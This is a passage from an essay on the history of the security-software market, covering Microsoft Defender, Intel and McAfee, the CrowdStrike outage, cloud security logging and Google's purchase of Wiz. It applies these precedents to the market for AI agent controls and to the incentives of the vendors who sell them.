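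Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, complained to Russia's competition authority in 2016 and to the European Commission and the German authority in June 2017. Reuters (2017) reported that Kaspersky accused Microsoft of abusing its dominance to push Windows 10 users towards Defender, leaving them with less protection and less choice. Microsoft admitted that Windows upgrades had temporarily disabled parts of some rival programs. According to IT Pro's *Kaspersky drops antitrust complaints against Microsoft* (2017), Microsoft said this affected only a few programs that were not yet compatible, and that Windows prompted users to install a newer version immediately afterwards.

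Kaspersky withdrew its complaints that August after Microsoft changed its practices to give antivirus companies more time to test their products before each Windows release and let them show their own renewal notices. The Register's *Kaspersky drops antivirus antitrust complaints against Microsoft* (2017) reports that expiry warnings would also stay on screen until the user renewed or chose another product. Kaspersky said Microsoft had addressed its concerns "completely", according to Redmondmag's *Kaspersky Lab Ending Microsoft Antitrust Complaints* (2017).

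The settlement left Defender in Windows, and no authority ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the law. The dispute was about timing and pop-up messages, which matter a great deal because Defender takes over whenever a subscription to another antivirus product lapses.

### Results for users and rivals

Microsoft's free antivirus was poor for several years. In late 2012 the testing laboratory AV-TEST refused to certify Security Essentials, which had stopped 64% of brand-new malware in its tests, compared with an industry average of 89%. Microsoft replied that the samples it missed had affected only 0.0033% of its customers. Both figures could be accurate, because AV-TEST counted every sample equally, while Microsoft counted how many customers encountered each one and could include only the infections it knew about.

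For a time, Microsoft was content for its free antivirus product to be worse than paid ones. In 2013 Holly Stewart, a manager at Microsoft's malware research centre, told the British magazine PC Pro that the company saw its product as a baseline. Microsoft was concentrating on the most common threats and sharing what it learned with other antivirus companies, partly because it did not want everyone to depend on one product.

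A weak default can still help people who would otherwise have no protection. Microsoft found that in the second half of 2012, 24% of PCs had no up-to-date antivirus protection, and these were 5.5 times as likely to be infected as protected PCs. That gap probably overstates the benefit of antivirus software, because people who neglect it may also take more risks online.

Suppose 100 PCs each encounter one new piece of malware. If 24 are unprotected and the other 76 have products that stop 89% of it, about 32 PCs become infected. Giving the 24 unprotected PCs a free product that stops 64% reduces the total to 17. The benefit would disappear if about 61 of the other 76 users dropped their better products for the free one.

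Defender later improved greatly. By 2018 AV-TEST was giving it full marks for protection, and in mid-2019 gave it the maximum overall score. It has tended to do worse in tests without an internet connection, because it relies heavily on analysis by Microsoft's servers. The improvement came as Microsoft began selling advanced versions of Defender to businesses, which gave the company a new reason to care about test results. Competition from better products and years of embarrassing scores probably helped too.

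The paid consumer market survived. In 2008 it was worth between $3.5 billion and $4 billion worldwide, according to figures in the Commission's decision. Gen Digital, which owns Norton, had revenue of about $3.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, though much of it came from newer services such as identity-theft protection. But there are fewer independent companies. The decision named AVG, Avast and Avira as the leaders in free antivirus, and Gen now owns all three. Defender may have encouraged these mergers, but so did the shift from PCs to phones.

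The established companies lost their position in the business market. Gartner estimated in 2009 that Symantec, McAfee and Trend Micro together held about 85% of it. Symantec sold its business division to the chip company Broadcom for $10.7 billion in 2019, and McAfee sold its own for $4 billion in 2021. The research firm IDC estimated that Microsoft had about a quarter of the market by 2023. In October 2026 IDC named Microsoft a leader in the field, according to Microsoft's announcement (Lefferts, 2026, *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader in the 2026 Worldwide Modern Endpoint*). IDC was assessing vendors, not testing how much malware their products stop.

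But Microsoft did not take the whole security market. CrowdStrike was founded in 2011, two years after Security Essentials came out, and had revenue of nearly $4 billion in the year to January 2025. It grew by selling businesses a service that detected intruders as well as viruses, and it relied on the kernel access that Microsoft had agreed to keep open.

### Intel buys McAfee

Intel's agreement in August 2010 to buy McAfee for $7.68 billion is the closest precedent for a chip maker selling safety tools. The two companies did not compete, and mergers of that kind rarely worry regulators. But Intel made more than 80% of the x86 processors in the world's computers, and nearly all computers running Windows needed security software.

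The European Commission was most concerned that Intel could give McAfee better access to its processors than it gave anyone else. Intel might leave some instructions undocumented, or speed up a sequence of code that only McAfee used. A rival told the Commission that such favouritism was more realistic than sabotage. It would also be harder to detect, since rivals' products would work as before while McAfee's ran faster. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, had added to these fears by telling investors that Intel and McAfee products would be "architected to run best together".

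The Commission also thought Intel might build McAfee's software into its chips so tightly that the software would interfere with other products. Some rivals imagined a hidden McAfee program in every processor, which Intel could activate and charge for after the PC was sold. Others shared Geer's worry that one flaw could affect nearly every PC.

Intel replied that processors run any company's instructions in the same way, and that hiding features would only make its chips less attractive. The Commission was not convinced, because few customers would give up Intel processors to keep their favourite antivirus program. It was less worried about Intel offering a discount on its processors and McAfee's software together. PC makers already preinstalled security software from only three companies, so most of McAfee's rivals had little business with them to lose.

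Intel's first offer, on 5 January 2011, excluded any technology that it developed jointly with McAfee, which would have left out the very products that worried its rivals. After they objected, Intel agreed to stronger terms on 20 January, to last five years:

| Concern | What Intel promised | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Secret features | To give rivals free documentation of the chip features McAfee used, a year before each new processor went on sale | Intel did not have to reveal how McAfee's products used them |
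| Better support for McAfee | At least ten full-time engineers to help other security companies | Intel could charge reasonable fees |
| Built-in security software | A way to turn it off if it interfered with a rival's product | Functions that protected the chip itself could stay on |
| Deliberate slowing of rivals | Not to design chips that slowed rival security software | Slowing was allowed if a genuine improvement made it unavoidable |
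| McAfee software on other chips | Not to make it run worse on rivals' processors | Intel did not have to optimise it for them |

An outside trustee would monitor Intel, and an arbitrator could settle disputes within six months. The trustee was Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, who had previously run Nokia (European Commission, *Monitoring Trustee in Case COMP/M.5984 –Intel/McAfee*, 2011). Intel told investors that the agreement would not interfere with its security plans (Sellers, *Note to Investment Community Regarding McAfee Transaction*, 2011).

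In September 2011, Intel and McAfee presented DeepSAFE, a technology that monitors the operating system from beneath it. Ordinary antivirus software depends on the kernel for information, so a rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) can deceive it. DeepSAFE used processor features to observe the kernel's memory directly. In a demonstration, it stopped a rootkit called Agony that it had not encountered before, according to eWeek's *Intel Unveils McAfee DeepSafe for Chip-Based Security* (2011). McAfee said Deep Defender, its first product to use DeepSAFE, could detect "nearly all kernel-mode malware" (IT Pro's *McAfee releases first DeepSAFE product*).

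DeepSAFE had a similar purpose to Nvidia's Sentry, but it ran on the same processor as the software it monitored. It used features that Intel had already built into its processors, and was not itself embedded in the chip. Intel had complained that security companies were using very few of these features, so the merger had a reasonable purpose, since a security company inside Intel could demonstrate what the chips could do. But other companies could use the features too, and in 2015 Microsoft used them to protect the Windows 10 kernel, which left less for a separate product to do.

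In September 2016, about seven months after its promises to the Commission expired, Intel agreed to sell a controlling 51% of McAfee to the investment firm TPG. The deal valued McAfee at $4.2 billion including debt, and Intel (2016) expected to receive $3.1 billion in cash and keep the other 49%. According to Daly's *Baking in security isn't a good recipe for Intel*, McAfee was worth $7 billion by the same measure in 2010. Daly's figures imply that its annual sales grew only from about $2 billion to $2.2 billion over those six years. In 2018 Intel announced that it would stop distributing McAfee's antivirus software.

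It is hard to know how much the Commission's conditions contributed to Intel's failure with McAfee. They may have removed the advantage that Intel was paying for, but hardware-based antivirus may also have been less useful than Intel hoped. PC sales were falling too, and Intel was shifting its focus to data centres. McAfee itself recovered, and in 2022, after it had sold its business division, investors paid more than $14 billion for the remaining consumer company. The security business was therefore still valuable, but Intel had failed to gain from combining it with chips.

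### The CrowdStrike outage

Microsoft's promise of equal access had a drawback that became obvious on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a driver, a program that runs inside the Windows kernel. That morning CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file that made the driver try to read memory outside the area it was supposed to use. An ordinary program would have crashed alone, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer. The driver also loads early in startup, so many computers crashed again every time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

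About 8.5 million computers failed. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World’s Biggest IT Outage* reported disruption to hospital appointments, businesses and tens of thousands of flights. Geller put the damage in the billions of dollars. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file after 78 minutes.

Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal that it could not close off Windows as Apple had closed off the Mac, because it had agreed with the European Commission in 2009 to give security companies the same access to Windows as its own products. According to MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024), Apple began moving other companies' software out of the Mac's kernel in 2019, so an update like the one that caused the outage could not have crashed Macs in the same way.

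Microsoft's claim was only partly right. The 2009 undertaking required it to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and to let rivals use them, but did not require those interfaces to be in the kernel. Microsoft could have built safer interfaces outside the kernel, moved Defender to them, and then closed the kernel to everyone. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the undertaking.

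However, the undertaking made it harder for Microsoft to close the kernel. Without it, Microsoft could have removed its rivals from the kernel and kept Defender there. The Internet Governance Project (2024) described a trade-off between mandated access and security, and noted that Germany's cybersecurity agency hoped Microsoft would restrict access to the kernel. Equal access outside the kernel avoids much of that trade-off, but it requires new interfaces, and Microsoft had little reason to build them quickly before the outage.

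Microsoft began testing such interfaces with security companies in 2025 and released them for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Windows now notifies a security product when, for example, a program tries to change a file or start another program, and the product can block the action without running its own code in the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight companies that plan to use the system. Bitdefender and Sophos expected to have products ready by the end of 2026, and the others during the first half of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender will be available only as a preview in early 2027.

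Security software can still run in the kernel. In 2025 CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described the new system as an optional alternative for security companies. CrowdStrike says it will use the system to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, not replace it. A faulty kernel driver could therefore still crash Windows. The security companies will also depend on Microsoft to decide which events their products can monitor, which is close to what they feared in 2006. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, acknowledged to CRN that Microsoft competes with these companies but said their success was in Microsoft's interest.

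Gradual release of updates, a less ambitious change, may have prevented more harm. Microsoft now requires it of the security companies it works with, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Gradual release also helps with faults unrelated to drivers. In April 2010, a McAfee update caused its antivirus program to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus and remove it, and many business PCs stopped working.

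### Viruses and agents

The disputes over access are a good precedent for agents, because security companies now need Nvidia's interfaces to BlueField-4 just as they needed Microsoft's kernel interfaces and Intel's documentation. Intel's 2011 promises could apply to Nvidia with few changes. Under them, Nvidia would document every feature that Sentry uses, give rivals that information before each new chip went on sale, and let customers turn Sentry off.

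An outage like CrowdStrike's is also possible. A faulty update to Sentry could cut off every agent in a data centre from its model at once. Recovery would be easier than in 2024 because the servers would keep running, but urgent work that relied on agents would still stop. Customers should ask Nvidia whether it rolls out Sentry updates gradually and what happens to agents when Sentry fails.

Agents differ from viruses in ways that weaken the comparison. An antivirus program can block a virus without disrupting anything the user wants, but an agent is doing work that the customer asked for, so a monitor has to stop the harmful part without losing the rest. Viruses also mostly harmed the owners of the infected PCs, who therefore had a reason to want better protection, whereas agents often harm outsiders.

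The biggest difference is in the sellers' incentives. A cloud provider charges for every hour or token an agent uses, so it earns more when the agent runs longer. Microsoft charged per copy of Windows and Symantec per year of protection, so neither earned more when the programs they checked ran longer. Malware also made Windows less attractive, which gave Microsoft good reason to stop it. Intel's position was a little closer to that of today's compute vendors, because virus scanning gives a processor more work and might have persuaded some customers to buy a faster one, but Intel sold each processor only once.

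Defender's improvement is therefore an encouraging precedent for controls that make agents safe enough to use more often. It is a much weaker precedent for controls that would make agents run less, such as spending caps, because Microsoft never had to give up sales to improve Defender. Defender also took about six years to go from failing AV-TEST's certification to getting full marks for protection, even with rivals' scores published beside its own throughout.

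## The cloud security precedent

Cloud providers have charged by use from the start, so their security record is a closer precedent for agent controls than that of Windows or Intel. They also had to decide early who was responsible when a customer's system failed.

Their answer is the shared responsibility model, under which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what runs on it. AWS calls its own part "security of the cloud" and the customer's part "security in the cloud". The dividing line depends on how much of the system the provider runs:

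| | Rented server | Service that hosts the customer's program | Finished software, such as online email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, machines and the separation of customers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| The program itself | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Accounts, permissions and data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Some such division is unavoidable, because AWS cannot know which of the refund shop's employees should see customers' addresses. But the provider designs the settings that customers get wrong. In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One, which stored it on AWS. The intruder used a badly configured firewall to request temporary passwords from an internal AWS service. Regulators fined the bank $80 million. AWS said, correctly, that its service had worked as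 designed, but Google's and Microsoft's clouds already required an extra line in such requests, which blocked simple versions of the attack. AWS released a safer version of the service that November at no charge, though customers had to switch it on.

AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell tools that find their customers' mistakes, which gives them a reason to leave confusing settings alone. If 2,000 customers each paid $2,000 a year for a tool that warns them about one such setting, redesigning the setting might cost the provider $1 million once, but it would also end $4 million a year in sales. Providers do make such changes, partly because a safer cloud attracts customers. In April 2023, 17 years after it began selling cloud storage, AWS started blocking public access to new storage areas by default, which removed a common cause of leaks.

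Charging customers for protection against the provider's mistakes is harder to defend than charging them for help with their own mistakes, which is at least consistent with the shared responsibility model.

### The log that cost extra

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, called Big Yellow Taxi, which used Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log to track access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

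The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

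Microsoft's email service accepts a digital token as proof that a user has signed in, and Microsoft signs each token with a secret key to show it is genuine. Storm-0558 had stolen a key created in 2016 and was using it to forge tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021, but it delayed the change and then stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes as well, and customers could not have prevented the breach.

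The State Department could see the MailItemsAccessed log only because it had bought G5, Microsoft's top licence for government agencies. Cheaper licences did not include the log. The department had paid extra for the log that revealed a failure in Microsoft's part of the shared responsibility model.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded many of the tokens it issued, which helped it recognise tokens it had not issued. Microsoft also lacked the logs it needed to work out how the group had stolen the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon found that it had no evidence for that explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024. Wiz, then an independent company, found that the key could have given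 access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported.

Some providers sold detailed security logs as part of a paid package, including Microsoft until shortly before the Cyber Safety Review Board's review. The board wrote, "This course of business should stop." It recommended that all access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, produce logs that the customer can read without extra charge, and that providers keep those logs for at least six months by default.

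Microsoft had given way before the board reported. On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, it promised to add MailItemsAccessed and more than 30 other types of log data to its standard service. It also doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. By February 2024 the free logs had reached all federal agencies that used Microsoft's audit service. These logs would have given the other victims the same data as the State Department, but not its Big Yellow Taxi alert or staff willing to follow up an alert that had been wrong before.

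### Which safety features should never cost extra?

Congress raised the question of charging for security in February 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. At a hearing that month, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security features were a profit centre. Smith replied that everything Microsoft did, apart from its philanthropy, was "designed to generate a return", according to the news organisation ProPublica.

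There is a reasonable case for Smith's position. Collecting and storing logs costs money, and including them in the standard price makes customers who never look at them pay too. Paid products also give a company a reason to improve its security, as the business versions of Defender did for Microsoft.

The case for charging for basic logs is weak, because these logs can expose the provider's own failures, and one customer's discovery protects the rest. Suppose an intruder enters 22 organisations, and each organisation with the right log has an independent 10% chance of noticing. If only one has the log, the chance that anybody notices is 10%. If all 22 have it, the chance is about 90%. No customer would count the benefit to the others when deciding whether to pay for the log.

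Several agent controls belong in the same category. A vendor should include a record of what the agent did and what the controls blocked, a way to stop the agent, isolation from other customers' agents, and prompt notice when one of the vendor's controls has failed. Most of these are cheap to supply. The refund shop's logs cost less than $2 a month on AWS. Its guardrail costs $150 because a model has to read every message, and charging for that by volume seems fair.

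The board made a similar distinction. It wanted providers to include the logs but expected many customers to need additional or outside tools to analyse them. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an independent analyst firm, advised customers to ask for the analysis tools as well, without having to buy premium products. That would help customers but could hurt other security companies. Those companies benefit from free logs, which their tools can read, but free analysis tools compete with their products.

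### Free upgrades for US agencies

Microsoft sells its office software in tiers. Many federal employees used a licence called G3, which covers programs such as Word and Outlook. G5 adds advanced security tools, and its list price is nearly 60% higher. Companies can buy equivalent licences called E3 and E5. By January 2023, Microsoft was taking in more than $20 billion a year from security.

Agencies had resisted G5 for years, partly because they already bought similar tools from other companies. After SolarWinds, Microsoft offered them a free year of Advanced Audit, the service that included MailItemsAccessed, but fewer agencies took it up than Microsoft wanted. The Biden administration then asked Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in existing licences. Microsoft was unwilling to give them away permanently. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, instead pledged $150 million in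 technical services at a White House summit in August 2021. Agencies could use the G5 security tools free for up to a year, and Microsoft consultants would install them and train staff.

ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft had designed the offer to lock agencies in, based on accounts from eight former employees, most of them anonymous. "It was explicit that this was the end game," one former sales leader said. The former employees said that all the Defense Department customers that accepted, including every military branch, began paying for G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same.

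A free year can permanently change an agency's decision, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agency pays other companies $2 million a year for security tools, upgrading to Microsoft's G5 would cost an extra $2.4 million a year, and switching in either direction costs $1.5 million. Over three years, keeping the existing tools would cost $6 million and moving to Microsoft's would cost $8.7 million, including the switch, so the agency declines. Microsoft then pays for the first year and the installation, and the agency drops its old tools. When the free year ends, staying with Microsoft for three years would cost $7.2 million and going back would cost $7.5 million, including the switch, so the agency stays, although neither product has improved.

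The agency may not have lost money, because the $2 million it saved during the free year would cover the higher price for five years. But Microsoft could later raise its price, or its rivals could give up on federal work and leave the agency with no other vendor to return to.

Microsoft's salespeople encouraged agencies to drop the other products by telling them G5 made them redundant. Microsoft internally called this the "take-out" strategy. Executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they lost federal business after the deals. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson and one of the few named sources, now works for Trellix and so has an interest in the story.

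Microsoft said its only goal was to answer an urgent government request for better security. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said agencies had been free to use other vendors and had kept the upgrades because they worked well. He added that competitors "should look inward". The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products. Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust concerns, but withdrew that claim after Tim Wu, the adviser involved, said he had given no approval.

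Both accounts could be right. G5 gave the State Department the log that exposed Storm-0558, so the tools were useful, and the renewals followed the pattern the salespeople described. It is less clear whether the offer was legal. Some contracting lawyers thought it might have broken federal rules against gifts from suppliers, but the one who argued this most strongly knew of no earlier case that had applied the rules this way.

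### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad competition inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that part of it concerned Entra ID, the identity service that Microsoft now also uses for agents. Competitors had complained that Microsoft made it harder for them to compete by bundling office and security software with its cloud. The inquiry continued under President Trump, and about a third of the FTC's questions to Microsoft were about AI, according to Fortune (2025).

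In early 2026 the FTC sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the demands covered the bundling of AI, security and identity software into products such as Windows and Office. The FTC had not made a decision at that point, and it does not appear to have announced a case or settlement since.

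Bloomberg also noted that a series of hacks had put pressure on Microsoft to build stronger security into its main products. Microsoft could therefore face complaints both for charging extra for security and for including it. The two complaints are easier to reconcile if regulators treat logs and analysis tools differently. Microsoft could give every customer the logs, in a format that any company's tools can read, and sell its own analysis tools separately at a price that lets others compete.

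Britain's CMA may act sooner. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the CMA was concerned about commercial practices and integration advantages that steer customers towards Microsoft's products. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, which Microsoft opposes. The proposal covers Defender, Entra and Intune, which manages employees' devices. The status would not impose any rules by itself, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), so the CMA would still have to decide what to require.

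### Wiz and the other independents

Independent security companies have grown large despite this. Palo Alto Networks had revenue of about $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025. Okta, which competes directly with Entra, had about $2.6 billion in the year to January 2025. These figures show that bundling did not close the market, though they don't show how many companies failed or never started because of Microsoft's bundles.

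Wiz grew fastest. Its four founders had sold an earlier company to Microsoft and worked on security for Azure before they started Wiz in 2020. By 2025 its annual recurring revenue was about $700 million, according to press reports, and about half of the hundred largest American companies were customers.

Wiz's product connects to a customer's cloud accounts through the providers' own interfaces, reads the settings, and scans copies of the servers' disks, so the customer does not have to install anything on each server. Wiz then maps how the problems it finds connect. Exposure to the internet, an old software flaw, and a password stored on disk might each be a minor concern alone. If one server has all three and the password opens the customer database, an intruder has a complete route to the data.

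Such a route can cross from one provider to another, for example when a server on AWS holds a password for a database on Google's cloud. Each provider's tools mostly worked best on its own platform, and a company using three clouds would have had to learn three sets of them. Wiz could show everything in one place. It also had no cloud of its own to protect, and its researchers published details of serious flaws in several providers' services.

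Google offered $23 billion for Wiz in 2024, and Wiz turned it down. In March 2025 they agreed on $32 billion, Google's largest purchase ever and roughly 46 times Wiz's reported recurring revenue. Google has the third-largest cloud business, after Amazon and Microsoft, so most large companies keep much of their data on a competitor's platform. Wiz gave Google a product it could sell to those companies straight away, and a chance to interest them in its own cloud. Google was also betting that AI use would increase spending on cloud security.

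The US Justice Department cleared the deal in November 2025, and the European Commission approved it without conditions in February 2026. The Commission considered whether Google could tie Wiz to its cloud or make it work less well on others, and concluded that customers had credible alternatives and could switch. It also found that the information Wiz would give Google about rival clouds was not commercially sensitive, since other security companies could generally get it too. Intel had to make commitments lasting five years to buy McAfee, but it made most of the world's PC processors, whereas Google was well behind the market leaders in cloud computing.

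When the deal closed in March 2026, Google repeated its promise that Wiz would keep working on AWS, Azure and Oracle's cloud, and there is no public sign that Wiz has stopped. Google has a strong financial reason to keep the promise. If Wiz's revenue were divided among the three largest clouds in proportion to their size, about four-fifths of it would come from customers of Amazon and Microsoft.

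Subtler favouritism is still possible. Wiz could support new Google services sooner than new AWS ones, or its researchers could spend less time looking for flaws in Google's cloud. Customers can check the first by comparing release dates, but the second is much harder to detect because nobody knows how many flaws exist. Wiz's success is therefore good evidence that an independent company can grow alongside cloud providers' own tools, but weaker evidence that it will stay independent.

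### From cloud security to agents

Agent controls divide responsibility much as cloud services do. AWS isolates one shop's agent from another's, and the shop sets the $100 refund limit. Arguments over blame will probably be similar too. If a forbidden request gets through because OpenShell was in audit mode, Nvidia could blame the customer for not changing the setting, and the customer could blame Nvidia for making it the default.

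The logging case applies almost unchanged to agents because it does not depend on office software. A flaw in a vendor's gateway or sandbox could affect thousands of customers, and a customer reading its own logs might again be the first to notice. Such a flaw would be harder to investigate publicly now than in 2023 because the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. ProPublica has also questioned the independence of the outside assessors the government relies on to check cloud providers' security claims.

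A company selling agent monitors would find it harder to follow Wiz's path. Wiz mainly needed to read settings and copies of disks, which cloud providers let any authorised company do. A monitor that stops a bad refund has to intercept the request, and AWS, Microsoft and Google have already put their own gateways at that point. The company can still win customers that run agents on several clouds, as Wiz did, but those customers would have to send their traffic through its monitor, or the vendors would have to give it a way to block actions.

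The federal upgrades depended much more on Microsoft's position in office software. Agencies already paid Microsoft for each employee, so it could offer G5 at a discount under an existing contract without competing for a new one. AWS and Nvidia have no comparable licence. Microsoft can repeat the approach with Agent 365, which it includes in a larger Microsoft 365 licence. A company that buys that licence for other reasons will have little reason to pay another vendor to manage its agents. Nvidia could not do the same with OpenShell, because OpenShell is open source.

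According to ProPublica, Microsoft salespeople expected the free upgrades to "spin the meter" on Azure, because agencies would buy other products that ran there and pay for the storage and computing they used. Any seller of compute could give away agent controls for the same reason. Before accepting such an offer, a customer should estimate its total bill after the free period, including compute, and the cost of removing the controls.
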